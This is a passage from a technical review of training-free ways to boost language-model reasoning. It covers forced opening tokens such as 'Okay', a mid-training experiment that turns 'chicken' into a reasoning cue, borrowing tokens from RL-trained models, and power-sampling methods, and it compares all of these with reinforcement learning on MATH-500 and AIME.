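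The search needs 9,600 responses but only has to be run once. Its main weakness is that it considers only openings the model is already likely to produce. "Okay" by itself ranks about 542nd as a first token for Olmo-3-7B, so neither this search nor branching over ten first tokens would find it. Yet forcing it gives 74.9% on MATH-500. Forcing only the period and blank line gives 76.6%, probably because the model then writes "Okay" 95% of the time.

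### One opening against reinforcement learning

The table compares each base model, with and without its opening, to an RL-trained version of the same model. All scores are pass@1.

| | Olmo-3-7B | With opening | After RL | Qwen3-14B | With opening | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
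| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

On MATH-500, forcing one or two tokens matches reinforcement learning on both models. On AIME, it matches reinforcement learning for Qwen3-14B but gives only about half of the improvement for Olmo-3-7B. Olmo's RL-trained score on GSM8K is strangely low for a model that gets 75% on harder problems, so beating that score is little evidence that forcing tokens works better. The openings came from mathematics problems, and on programming tasks they helped Olmo and hurt Qwen.

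The baseline here is stronger than greedy decoding or sampling without an instruction, because both prompts already ask for step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues also ran an automatic prompt optimizer, which had access to the correct answers to its practice problems and to an OpenAI model. For Olmo-3-7B, the optimizer selected the opening "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0% on MATH-500. Starting with "Okay", which contains no advice, scored 11 points higher.

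Olmo-3-7B's pass@16 on MATH-500 rose only from 94.0% to 95.4%. The model could already solve nearly all of these problems in 16 tries, and the opening made a single try more reliable. Qwen3-14B's pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose much more, from 37.9% to 61.5%, so on hard problems the opening also led to solutions that 16 ordinary tries had missed.

Reinforcement learning makes the same openings more common. The probability of the selected opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. To find out whether this accounts for the higher scores, the experimenters let one model write the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other model write the rest:

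| Olmo-3-7B writes the opening | Olmo-3-7B writes the rest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL-trained | 43.7% |
| RL-trained | Base | 77.7% |
| RL-trained | RL-trained | 75.1% |

The result depends almost entirely on which model writes the opening. The RL-trained model gains little from its training if it has to continue the base model's opening, which is more persuasive evidence than the change in probabilities. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. An RL-trained version of the larger Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% with the prompt used in its training and 54.3% with a different one, but forcing the opening raised the second score to 92.4%.

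The method fails on some models. None of the openings tested on Llama-3.1-8B raised its MATH-500 score above 2%, and every opening lowered the score when the prompt included worked examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematical text and already writes out solutions, gained at most 3 points. Olmo's instruction-tuned version gained 1.6 points, and its reasoning version gained nothing. These Olmo results are consistent with Kim and No's finding that further training makes models reason from almost any first token.

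### Longer responses as an explanation

Forcing the opening words raised Olmo-3-7B's average response from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the extra computation might explain the gain. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

Longer responses aren't enough by themselves to raise the score. Some of the other candidate openings led to responses twice as long as those after "Okay" but scored below the unforced model. Ten openings made of random tokens also produced longer responses, and they scored between 27% and 47%, compared with 41.5% with no forced opening.

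The experimenters then cut off all responses at the same number of tokens and counted only answers that appeared before the cut. Responses opening with "Okay" were more accurate at limits of 1,000 tokens and above, and they reached the RL-trained model's accuracy with about half the tokens. Finally, the experimenters spent the extra computing on a majority vote over responses without the opening. Olmo-3-7B needed nine of these responses, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one response with the opening. Qwen3-14B needed 18 responses and 8.7 times as many tokens. Few decoding methods do this well when compared using equal amounts of computing.

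### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning word

"Okay" may have this effect because of mid-training, a late stage of base-model training on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text. Olmo's mix includes about 149,000 documents of step-by-step reasoning written by other models, and 83% of them begin with "Okay". That is only a correlation, so Wang and colleagues edited the text and repeated part of the training.

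They started from Olmo-3-7B as it was before mid-training, and trained three copies on 10 billion tokens each. The first copy got the original text. For the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third got the "chicken" text with one more change: in short question-and-answer documents, they replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs. These are the MATH-500 scores, with each word forced after a period and a blank line:

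| Forced opening | Original text | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Okay" also introduces questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

After the original training, forcing the model to start with "Chicken" made it invent a problem about chicken nuggets. After the edit, it continued with phrases like "Chicken, let's see" and solved the given problem. In the middle of ordinary sentences, the model still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food. The effect was even larger on GSM8K, where accuracy after "Chicken" rose from 2.2% to 60.6%.

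This is causal evidence that the model learned the behavior before decoding. The first two copies started from the same weights and saw the same documents in the same order, and the experimenters tested them with the same decoding algorithm, prompt, sampling settings and forced word. "Chicken" works in one model and fails in the other, so the difference must come from what the edited text taught them. In the third copy, "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the one it had, while "Chicken" and "Hmm" still produced correct solutions. That copy could still solve the problems and had lost only the connection between "Okay" and solving them.

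The edits also raised accuracy with no forced opening, from 13.8% to 23.3% in one copy and 26.7% in the other, and it is unclear why. This side effect is too small to explain the jump after "Chicken", because accuracy after "Okay" rose by only 6 points in the second copy. "Okay" still worked in that copy although mid-training no longer included it, which may be because the opening already helped Olmo before mid-training. "Hmm" works about as well as "Okay" despite starting only 13 of the reasoning documents, so the model must have learned something broader than a link to one frequent word.

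The "chicken" result also appeared in larger and different experiments. With the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training, the edit raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 18.2% to 76.9%, slightly higher than after "Okay". The same pattern appeared in SmolLM3-3B, another open base model, and when the experimenters changed "Alright" to "Duck".

They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. With the instruction "Think duck duck goose" and no forced opening, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 6.4% to 16.5%. The same model scored 14.9% with "Think step by step". An instruction to reason may therefore work partly like a forced opening, because the phrase is associated with worked solutions in the training text.

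This shows that the base model learned to reason before anyone chose a decoding algorithm. However, some of the reasoning documents it learned from came from QwQ and Gemini, which had already gone through further training. A current base model that reasons after "Okay" is partly imitating such models, so it is a poor guide to what a model could learn from human writing alone.

### Borrowing tokens from the RL-trained model

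A forced opening had a much smaller effect in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. The experimenters tested the small base model Qwen3-4B and an RL-trained version of it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem. The RL-trained model typically starts with "Alright, I have this problem", so they forced the base model to start with "Alright".

To study later choices, they also built a hybrid of the two models. At every step, both models receive the question and the text so far, and the decoder compares their most probable next tokens. If the tokens match, it samples from the base model as usual; otherwise, it uses the RL-trained model's token. The tokens differ at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 per response, and always at the first position, where the RL-trained model's token is "Alright".

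| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Forced "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Forced "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL-trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Forcing the base model to open with "Alright" gives 35% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, and borrowing tokens throughout gives 90%. The 35% is rough because adding "I" to the opening cuts it to 17%, and repeated runs of the unaltered base model ranged from 8.2% to 10.3%. Borrowing later tokens as well adds 5.2 points over forcing the opening alone. This gain is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.6 points.

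Borrowing a token removes the random draw at that position and also brings in the other model's token. The row with the base model's own top token separates these two effects. In that row, the RL-trained model only marks the positions, and the base model fills them with its most probable token. Removing the randomness this way adds 1.5 points over forcing the opening alone, which could be noise. The other 3.7 points come from using the RL-trained model's tokens.

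Those choices carry information that the base model lacks. The RL-trained model chooses each borrowed token based on the whole solution so far, and its weights reflect training on many thousands of attempts marked right or wrong. The base model failed all 16 attempts at one problem, which was to count the integer solutions to an equation that splits into two cases. In a hybrid response, the base model added 51 and 67 to get 118 and would have started a new heading, but the RL-trained model supplied "Wait" instead. The base model then checked for overlap, found one solution that it had counted twice, and correctly answered 117. It did most of the check itself but needed the borrowed token to start it. Other borrowed tokens supply part of the solution directly, such as a 6 where the base model would have written an incorrect length of 0.

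The experimenters examined 38 correct hybrid responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 tries. Three-quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, and under 3% were to "Wait" and similar markers. This makes it hard to replace the RL-trained model with a rule. Inserting "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions cut pass@1 to 4.5%, and inserting it whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens cut it to 6.3%. Wang and colleagues similarly found that inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy to about 70%, but inserting it at the start of the third to sixth lowered accuracy below the level without it.

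A classifier that used only the base model's probabilities could locate most of the positions where the RL-trained model's distribution differed sharply. The difficult part was choosing the right token at those positions. The hybrid is therefore useful for studying reinforcement learning, but its 18.4% is weak evidence of the base model's latent ability.

With 256 tries per problem, the RL-trained model loses its lead:

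| Pass@256 on AIME | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.6% | 68.3% |
| RL-trained model | 61.4% | 66.8% |
| Hybrid | 67.5% | 72.5% |

The base model can thus find correct answers to most of these problems, but only rarely. The hybrid does best, perhaps because the borrowed tokens improve its reasoning while random draws from the base model keep its solutions varied. Its lead over the smaller RL-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Using the RL-trained model for 92% of whole responses and the base model for the rest gave only 61.5%, so combining the models within each response matters. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some successes in 256 tries are bound to be lucky guesses, and a method with more varied answers gets more of them. The hybrid also runs both models at every step, so it takes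 more compute per try.

### Transferring the change from a smaller model

The hybrid requires an RL-trained version of the model it is trying to improve, in which case one might as well use that version. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, tried to avoid this by borrowing from a smaller model. They run a large base model next to a small base model and its RL-trained version, and add the change in the small model's logits to the large model's:

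$$z = z_{\text{large base}} + \lambda\,(z_{\text{small RL}} - z_{\text{small base}})$$

The main experiments use $\lambda = 1$. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's logit for "check" by 2 at some point in a solution. The method then also raises the large model's logit for "check" by 2, which multiplies its probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before rescaling. The large model's probabilities stay the same wherever training left the small model's logits unchanged.

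The idea depends on reinforcement learning changing few tokens, and changing them similarly in models of different sizes. When Ouyang and colleagues fed solutions from an RL-trained model with 32 billion weights into its base model, the base model's most probable next token matched the solution 95% of the time. The 5% that didn't match is close to the 4% of tokens borrowed in the hybrid.

These are their results for the base model Qwen2.5-32B, with the scores of the small RL-trained models for comparison:

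| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | 68.6% | 3.3% |
| With the change from a 7B model | 79.0% | 16.4% |
| With the change from a 14B model | 80.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after RL | 81.3% | 27.6% |
| 7B model after RL, by itself | 76.3% | 15.6% |
| 14B model after RL, by itself | 78.2% | 14.4% |

With the change from the 14B model, the large base model gets 95% of the improvement that its own reinforcement learning would give on MATH-500, and 62% on AIME. But the small RL-trained models do nearly as well by themselves. Combining one with the large base model adds 2.5 to 2.7 points to the small model's score on MATH-500 and 0.8 to 3.9 on AIME, and it requires running three models. The gains over the large base model are also measured across different decoding rules, since that model's own scores come from greedy decoding and the others from sampling.

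As with the hybrid, the added logits bring in the results of training that the large base model never had. But the transfer suggests that this training is partly about when to check or change direction, since a smaller model can pass on that kind of change without knowing more mathematics than the larger one.

### Why one opening gives all of the gain or a third of it

The two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how much an opening can do, but they differ in almost every setting:

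| | Wang and colleagues | *What RL Brings to Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Mainly Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B |
| Main benchmark | MATH-500 | AIME, 2022 to 2025 |
| Token limit | 31,744 | 8,192 |
| Prompt | Plain text | Chat format |
| Reinforcement learning | Olmo's released model; for Qwen, 300 steps on 7,500 problems | 460 steps on a set of about 17,000 problems |
| Forced opening | Chosen by search for each base model | First word of the RL-trained model |

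Model size is at most a partial explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, where the opening "To determine" raised MATH-500 accuracy from 54.9% to 71.5%, compared with 75.4% after reinforcement learning. The opening therefore achieved 81% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, a smaller share than for Qwen3-14B but far more than a third.

How much of the improvement from reinforcement learning an opening can give probably depends on the benchmark. For Olmo-3-7B, the opening gave all of it on MATH-500 but only 49% on AIME 2024 and 60% on AIME 2025. A hard problem has more chances to go wrong after a good start, so later choices should matter more. But Qwen3-14B doesn't fit this pattern, since its opening matched reinforcement learning on AIME too. For Qwen3-4B, the only comparison on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024 used a different prompt from the one in its reinforcement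 learning. With that prompt, an opening of a line break and "To" beat the RL-trained model by 65.6% to 58.6% on MATH-500 and by 10.4% to 5.0% on AIME 2024. Since the unfamiliar prompt lowered the RL-trained model's scores, these results don't show whether an opening's share shrinks on harder problems.

Nobody has tested how the token limit affects the AIME result. The RL-trained Qwen3-4B averages about 6,500 tokens per response, so a limit of 8,192 must cut some responses short. A higher limit might help the base model when its response starts with "Alright", but it could help the RL-trained model as much or more, which would shrink the opening's share further.

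The opening's share of the improvement depends on the reinforcement learning recipe, because the same gain is a smaller share of a larger improvement. The RL-trained Qwen3-4B in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reached 84.4% on MATH-500, 9 points more than the one Wang and colleagues trained. With that stronger model as the reference, the 16.6 points from "To determine" would be a little over half of the improvement instead of 81%. This calculation is crude because it combines scores from different prompts, and no one has compared the two recipes directly.

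The prompt may be the most important difference. With the chat format and no forced opening, Qwen3-4B already scored 71.1% on MATH-500, almost exactly what it scored with the plain prompt and "To determine". In the AIME experiment, "To" was also the base model's most likely first token in about half of the responses. The chat format may therefore have produced much of the gain that an opening can give, leaving less for "Alright" to add. Running the label-free search with the chat format would test this and show whether "Alright" was a good choice for Qwen3-4B.

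## Sampling whole answers by their probability: power sampling

A forced opening helps because an early choice affects everything after it, but someone first has to find a good opening. Power sampling has no fixed opening and instead favors early choices that lead to complete answers with high probability under the model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed the method after several studies had suggested that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model's distribution, meaning that it moves probability towards outputs that were already likely. If reinforcement learning does only that, one could define a sharpened distribution and sample from it without any training.

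### The power distribution

Take the probability of every possible answer $y$ to a question $x$, raise it to a power $\alpha$ above 1, and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

If one answer is twice as probable as another under plain sampling, it becomes 16 times as probable as the other at a power of 4. A power of 1 changes nothing, and an extremely high power leaves only the most probable answer.

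Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it works on one token at a time, and the result is different. Suppose that a model writes answers of two tokens, using only "a" and "b". It writes "ab" with probability 0.45, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.275 each. (Karan and Du give a similar example, but their printed probabilities add up to only 0.90.) With a power of 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, the two possible first tokens get these weights:

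| First token | Low temperature: add, then square | Power distribution: square, then add |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.45² = 0.2025 | 0.45² = 0.2025 |
| "b" | (0.275 + 0.275)² = 0.3025 | 0.275² + 0.275² = 0.1513 |

After rescaling, low temperature starts with "b" 60% of the time, while the power distribution starts with "a" 57% of the time. In general, low temperature gives a first token $v$ a power of a sum, and the power distribution gives it a sum of powers:

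$$\Big(\sum_{y \text{ starting with } v} P(y \mid x)\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad \text{against} \qquad \sum_{y \text{ starting with } v} P(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

The left side favors tokens with many continuations of middling probability, while the right side favors tokens with at least one very probable continuation.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as a correction to low temperature. Each token's weight is its probability raised to the power $\alpha$, multiplied by a look-ahead factor. This factor is the sum of the probabilities of all the token's continuations, each raised to $\alpha$. In the example, "a" has one certain continuation, so its factor is 1. "b" has two equally likely continuations, so its factor is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which reduces its weight from 0.3025 to 0.1513.

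They illustrate why this could help reasoning with an imaginary model that has to add 2 and 2. The model makes a plan 40% of the time and is then right 95% of the time. Otherwise it guesses and is right 55% of the time. Plain sampling therefore gets 71% right. A temperature of 0.25 makes the model guess even more often and gets 74% right. The power distribution with a power of 4 gets 86% right, because planning puts nearly all of its 0.40 probability on one answer (0.38), while guessing splits its 0.60 into 0.33 and 0.27. The example works only because the most probable text is correct.

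### The original sampler

Nobody can compute the denominator of the power distribution, which has a term for every possible answer. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953, avoids the problem because it only compares two answers at a time, and the denominator cancels out of the comparison. Karan and Du's version works like this:

1. Write the first 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
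2. Pick a random position in the text so far, delete everything from there on, and rewrite it at the same temperature.
3. Compare the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$, and accept the new one with probability $A$. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten attempts.
5. Add another 192 tokens and return to step 2, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

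The acceptance probability is

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(y' \mid x)^\alpha}{P(y \mid x)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability that rewriting $y$ produces $y'$. The first fraction favors more probable texts. The second corrects for the fact that the rewriting itself produces some texts more often than others. If the rewriting used plain sampling, the product would simplify to the ratio of the two probabilities raised to $\alpha - 1$. At a power of 4, the sampler would then always accept a text twice as probable as the old one, and would accept a text half as probable one time in eight. Given enough steps, this procedure provably produces answers with the frequencies of the power distribution.

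The average answer on MATH-500 has 679 tokens, and Karan and Du calculate that producing it with power sampling takes 8.84 times as many tokens as normal. This multiplier grows in proportion to the length of the answer. The waiting time increases by even more than the token count, since each rewrite has to finish before the next one starts. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured 16 to 28 times the normal time on MATH-500 in *Power-SMC*, depending on the model.

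### The reported gains

These are Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per problem:

| | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling, power 4 | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling scores 25.2 points higher than plain sampling and comes within 4 points of the RL-trained model. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, gives 19.4 of those points. Sampling whole answers by their probability adds the other 5.8. Low temperature also gives three-quarters of the gain on HumanEval and two-thirds on GPQA, where the remaining 3.6 points amount to seven questions.

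Power sampling scores higher than reinforcement learning on HumanEval, but the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. The largest difference is for Phi-3.5-mini, a small instruction-tuned model from Microsoft, which scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% after reinforcement learning. Without either method it scored 21.3%, so the training made it worse at programming, and the trained version is a weak baseline.

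Karan and Du also report that power sampling keeps answers varied. On MATH-500, its pass@k is higher than the RL-trained model's for every $k$ above 1. It starts above the base model's pass@k and meets it at large $k$. Azizi and colleagues found the same pattern, with power sampling solving about 98% of problems in 16 tries and the RL-trained model about 90%. Since power sampling only matches the base model at large $k$, it seems mostly to make the base model's existing solutions more frequent.

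### Faster samplers

Three groups have since tried to sample from the power distribution more efficiently. Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor directly. They take eight candidate continuations, extend each one eight times with the model, and choose among the candidates using the probabilities of these extensions. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this cut the average time per MATH-500 problem from 2.5 minutes to 13 seconds.

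Power-SMC, the method of Azizi and colleagues, writes 64 answers side by side at a temperature of 0.25. Each one carries a weight, which the method updates after every token by multiplying it by

$$\sum_v p(v)^\alpha$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ that could have come next. This number is close to 1 when the model is almost certain of the next token and close to 0 when many tokens are about equally likely, so answers lose weight wherever the model was unsure. Every 64 tokens, the method checks whether a few answers hold most of the weight. If they do, it copies those answers, drops light ones, and resets the weights. At the end, it draws one answer at random according to weight. Power-SMC takes 1.5 to 3.1 times the normal time on MATH-500, though only because a graphics processor can write 64 answers at once. The number of tokens is still up to 64 times as high.

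Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, keep Karan and Du's algorithm but change where it starts rewriting. A solution contains a few decisions, such as which method of proof to use, and many tokens that carry them out. A random position usually falls among those tokens, so the original sampler mostly rewrites details. Zhou and colleagues instead rewrite mostly from positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, meaning that the next token has suddenly become harder to predict. To test this choice, they rewrote MATH-500 solutions 16 times from the same position. The share of distinct final answers was 0.63 after large jumps and 0.47 at positions with little or no jump.

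They also reran the competing methods, which allows two comparisons for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| | Original reports | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8% | 73.1% |
| Look-ahead estimates | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Power-SMC | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| Rewriting at entropy jumps | | 79.0% |

The faster samplers match or beat the original, and in the second column they score about 10 points higher than low-temperature sampling. Azizi and colleagues report the best score of any method without training in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

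However, an ordinary majority vote is a strong alternative. Ji and colleagues found that a vote over 16 answers scored 78.9% on the same model, more than either their method or the RL-trained model. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, their method scored higher, at 70.8% compared with 67.0% for the vote. Power sampling is easier to use than voting when there is no short final answer to vote on.

### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

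Power sampling algorithms are guaranteed to sample from the power distribution only as the number of steps or candidates grows very large. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that neither ten steps nor 64 candidates is enough. When they ran Karan and Du's algorithm for 400 steps at high powers, it accepted almost any text that was more probable than the last and then got stuck. In Power-SMC, about eight of the 64 answers held nearly all the weight within 64 tokens of each reset, and by the end all 64 had one of six beginnings. Changing the power from 1.5 to 4 hardly affected how probable Power-SMC's answers were, although the power should control this.

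If the samplers miss their target, something simpler might explain the gains. Talwar and colleagues tried two kinds of best-of-N selection, both with answers written at a temperature of 0.25. The first finishes all the answers and returns the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The second writes 16 answers in parallel, and after every 64 tokens it keeps the four most probable and copies them. It has no weights and doesn't try to approximate any distribution. These are the MATH-500 scores:

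| | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best finished answer | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best partial answers, copied | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Fine-tuned to the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Copying the best partial answers reproduces 80% to 100% of Power-SMC's advantage over low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, however, copying scores 2 to 3 points below low-temperature sampling on every model, while Power-SMC stays within 1.5 points of it.

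Most of power sampling's advantage over picking the best finished answer seems to come from abandoning weak answers early and spending the computation on better ones. In Azizi and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, picking the most probable of 64 finished answers scored 71.4% on MATH-500, compared with 76.1% for Power-SMC. Zhou and colleagues gave best-of-N the same number of tokens as their own sampler, and it lost in five of six settings, even at low temperature. These results seem to contradict the claim that selection explains the gains, but both controls select only among finished answers. When Azizi and colleagues turned off the copying and dropping in Power-SMC, its score fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, about the level of best-of-64. This kind of early selection is a form of search guided by the model's own probabilities, and it works whether or not it reaches the power distribution.

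Plain-sampling scores also vary more across these papers than low-temperature scores do. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Karan and Du report 49.8% with plain sampling, Talwar and colleagues 39.0%, and Zhou and colleagues 35.9%. At a temperature of 0.25, all three scores lie between 62.3% and 63.1%. Gains over plain sampling are therefore hard to compare across papers, and low-temperature sampling is a much better baseline.

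### What happens when a model does reach it

To find out whether the power distribution is worth reaching, Talwar and colleagues trained a model to produce it. They used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the base model's log-probability of the answer, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. With reward $r(y)$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best possible model for such an objective is proportional to $P(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Setting $r(y) = \beta(\alpha - 1)\log P(y \mid x)$ turns this into

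$$P(y \mid x) \cdot P(y \mid x)^{\alpha - 1} = P(y \mid x)^\alpha$$

which is the power distribution before rescaling. No correct answers enter the training. The resulting model does respond to the power, producing more probable answers as it rises.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this version had the best scores, with 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, where the next-best method had 36.5%. According to the paper's text, best-of-N did better on GPQA, but in its results table the fine-tuned version scored higher on both models that finished training. On Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than Power-SMC in mathematics. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it collapsed into very short answers.

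The collapse follows from the definition, because any single long solution is far less probable than a bare answer. Suppose that a model gives a one-token answer 1% of the time, and otherwise writes one of many 200-token solutions in which every token has a probability of 0.95. Each solution then has a probability of about 0.000035. Under plain sampling, the solutions add up to 99%. But raising each probability to the fourth power before adding shrinks the long solutions so much that the bare answer ends up with more than 99.99% of the probability.

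For a base model that sometimes skips the reasoning, sampling from the exact power distribution can therefore remove the chain of thought that makes answers accurate. Instruction-tuned models are less at risk because they rarely answer without reasoning. The usual samplers probably avoid the problem because they start from a worked solution and seldom rewrite it from the first token. In Karan and Du's experiment, the average answer grew from 600 to 679 tokens.

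Mild sharpening looks more promising for finding hidden abilities. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning to a power of 1.5 raised pass@k on MATH-500 at large $k$, while higher powers lowered it. The milder fine-tuning made some correct solutions that the original model almost never produced common enough to appear among the samples. Part of the gain may come from temperature alone, since the fine-tuned model also samples at a temperature of 1/1.5, which removes many bad tokens.

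### Harder problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the source of the experiment with borrowed tokens, also includes a test of power sampling. The experimenters used Karan and Du's algorithm with a power of 4 and ten steps per block, and compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95. This is a stronger baseline than plain sampling. All scores are pass@1:

| | Greedy | Sampling | Power sampling | After RL |
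|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

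Power sampling gains 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 and has no consistent effect on AIME. The MATH-500 result agrees well with that of Zhou and colleagues, who reran the same algorithm on Qwen3-8B and gained 2.2 points over low temperature. Power sampling trails reinforcement learning by about 10 points here, compared with 4 in Karan and Du's main example, presumably because the reinforcement learning was more effective.

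The set of problems solved did not grow either. In eight tries per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 MATH problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. It solved two problems only with power sampling and ten only with ordinary sampling. The higher pass@1 came from solving the same problems more reliably.

On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The method is naturally prone to repetition because a long loop can be among the most probable texts a model can write.

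Zhou and colleagues did find gains on AIME problems, using the 2026 contest and 64 runs per problem. Qwen3-8B scored 6.4% at low temperature, 9.5% with Karan and Du's algorithm, and 10.3% with the entropy-guided version. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.4% at low temperature and 13.1% with the entropy-guided version. The gains amount to one or two problems out of 30, and the Qwen3-8B baseline is less than a third of the other study's. The studies also used different contest years and length limits, so it remains unclear whether power sampling helps on problems this hard.

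### When sharpening raises accuracy

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when a higher power makes a correct answer more likely. For a given question, let $C$ be the sum of $P(y \mid x)^\alpha$ over all correct answers and $W$ the same sum over all wrong ones. An answer drawn from the power distribution is correct with probability $r = C/(C + W)$, so the odds of a correct answer are $C/W$ and the log-odds are $\log C - \log W$.

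Increasing $\alpha$ slightly changes $\log C$ at the rate

$$\frac{d \log C}{d\alpha} = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct } y} P(y \mid x)^\alpha \log P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{\text{correct } y} P(y \mid x)^\alpha} = \mu_C$$

This is the average log-probability that the base model gives to correct answers, weighted by how often the power distribution produces them. The same step for wrong answers gives $\mu_W$. The log-odds therefore change at the rate $\mu_C - \mu_W$, and converting odds back to a probability gives

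$$\frac{dr}{d\alpha} = r(1 - r)(\mu_C - \mu_W)$$

Raising the power increases accuracy if correct answers have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones, and lowers accuracy if they have a lower one. The factor $r(1-r)$ is largest when the model is right half the time and close to zero when it almost always fails. Accuracy on a problem that the model solves in 2% of tries therefore rises slowly with sharpening, even if correct answers have the higher average log-probability. This may help explain the weak results on AIME.

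The gap can change sign as the power increases, because the averages depend more and more on the most probable answers. At very high powers, only the most probable correct answer and the most probable wrong one matter. Suppose a model can reach the correct result through six solutions, each with a probability of 0.08. It also has one wrong solution with a probability of 0.12 and 40 others with a probability of 0.01 each, all leading to different wrong results.

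| Power | Correct result | Most common wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 54.2% | 45.7% |
| 8 | 19.0% | 81.0% |

A power of 2 helps because it suppresses the 40 rare mistakes. Higher powers increasingly favor the one wrong solution that is more probable than any single correct one.

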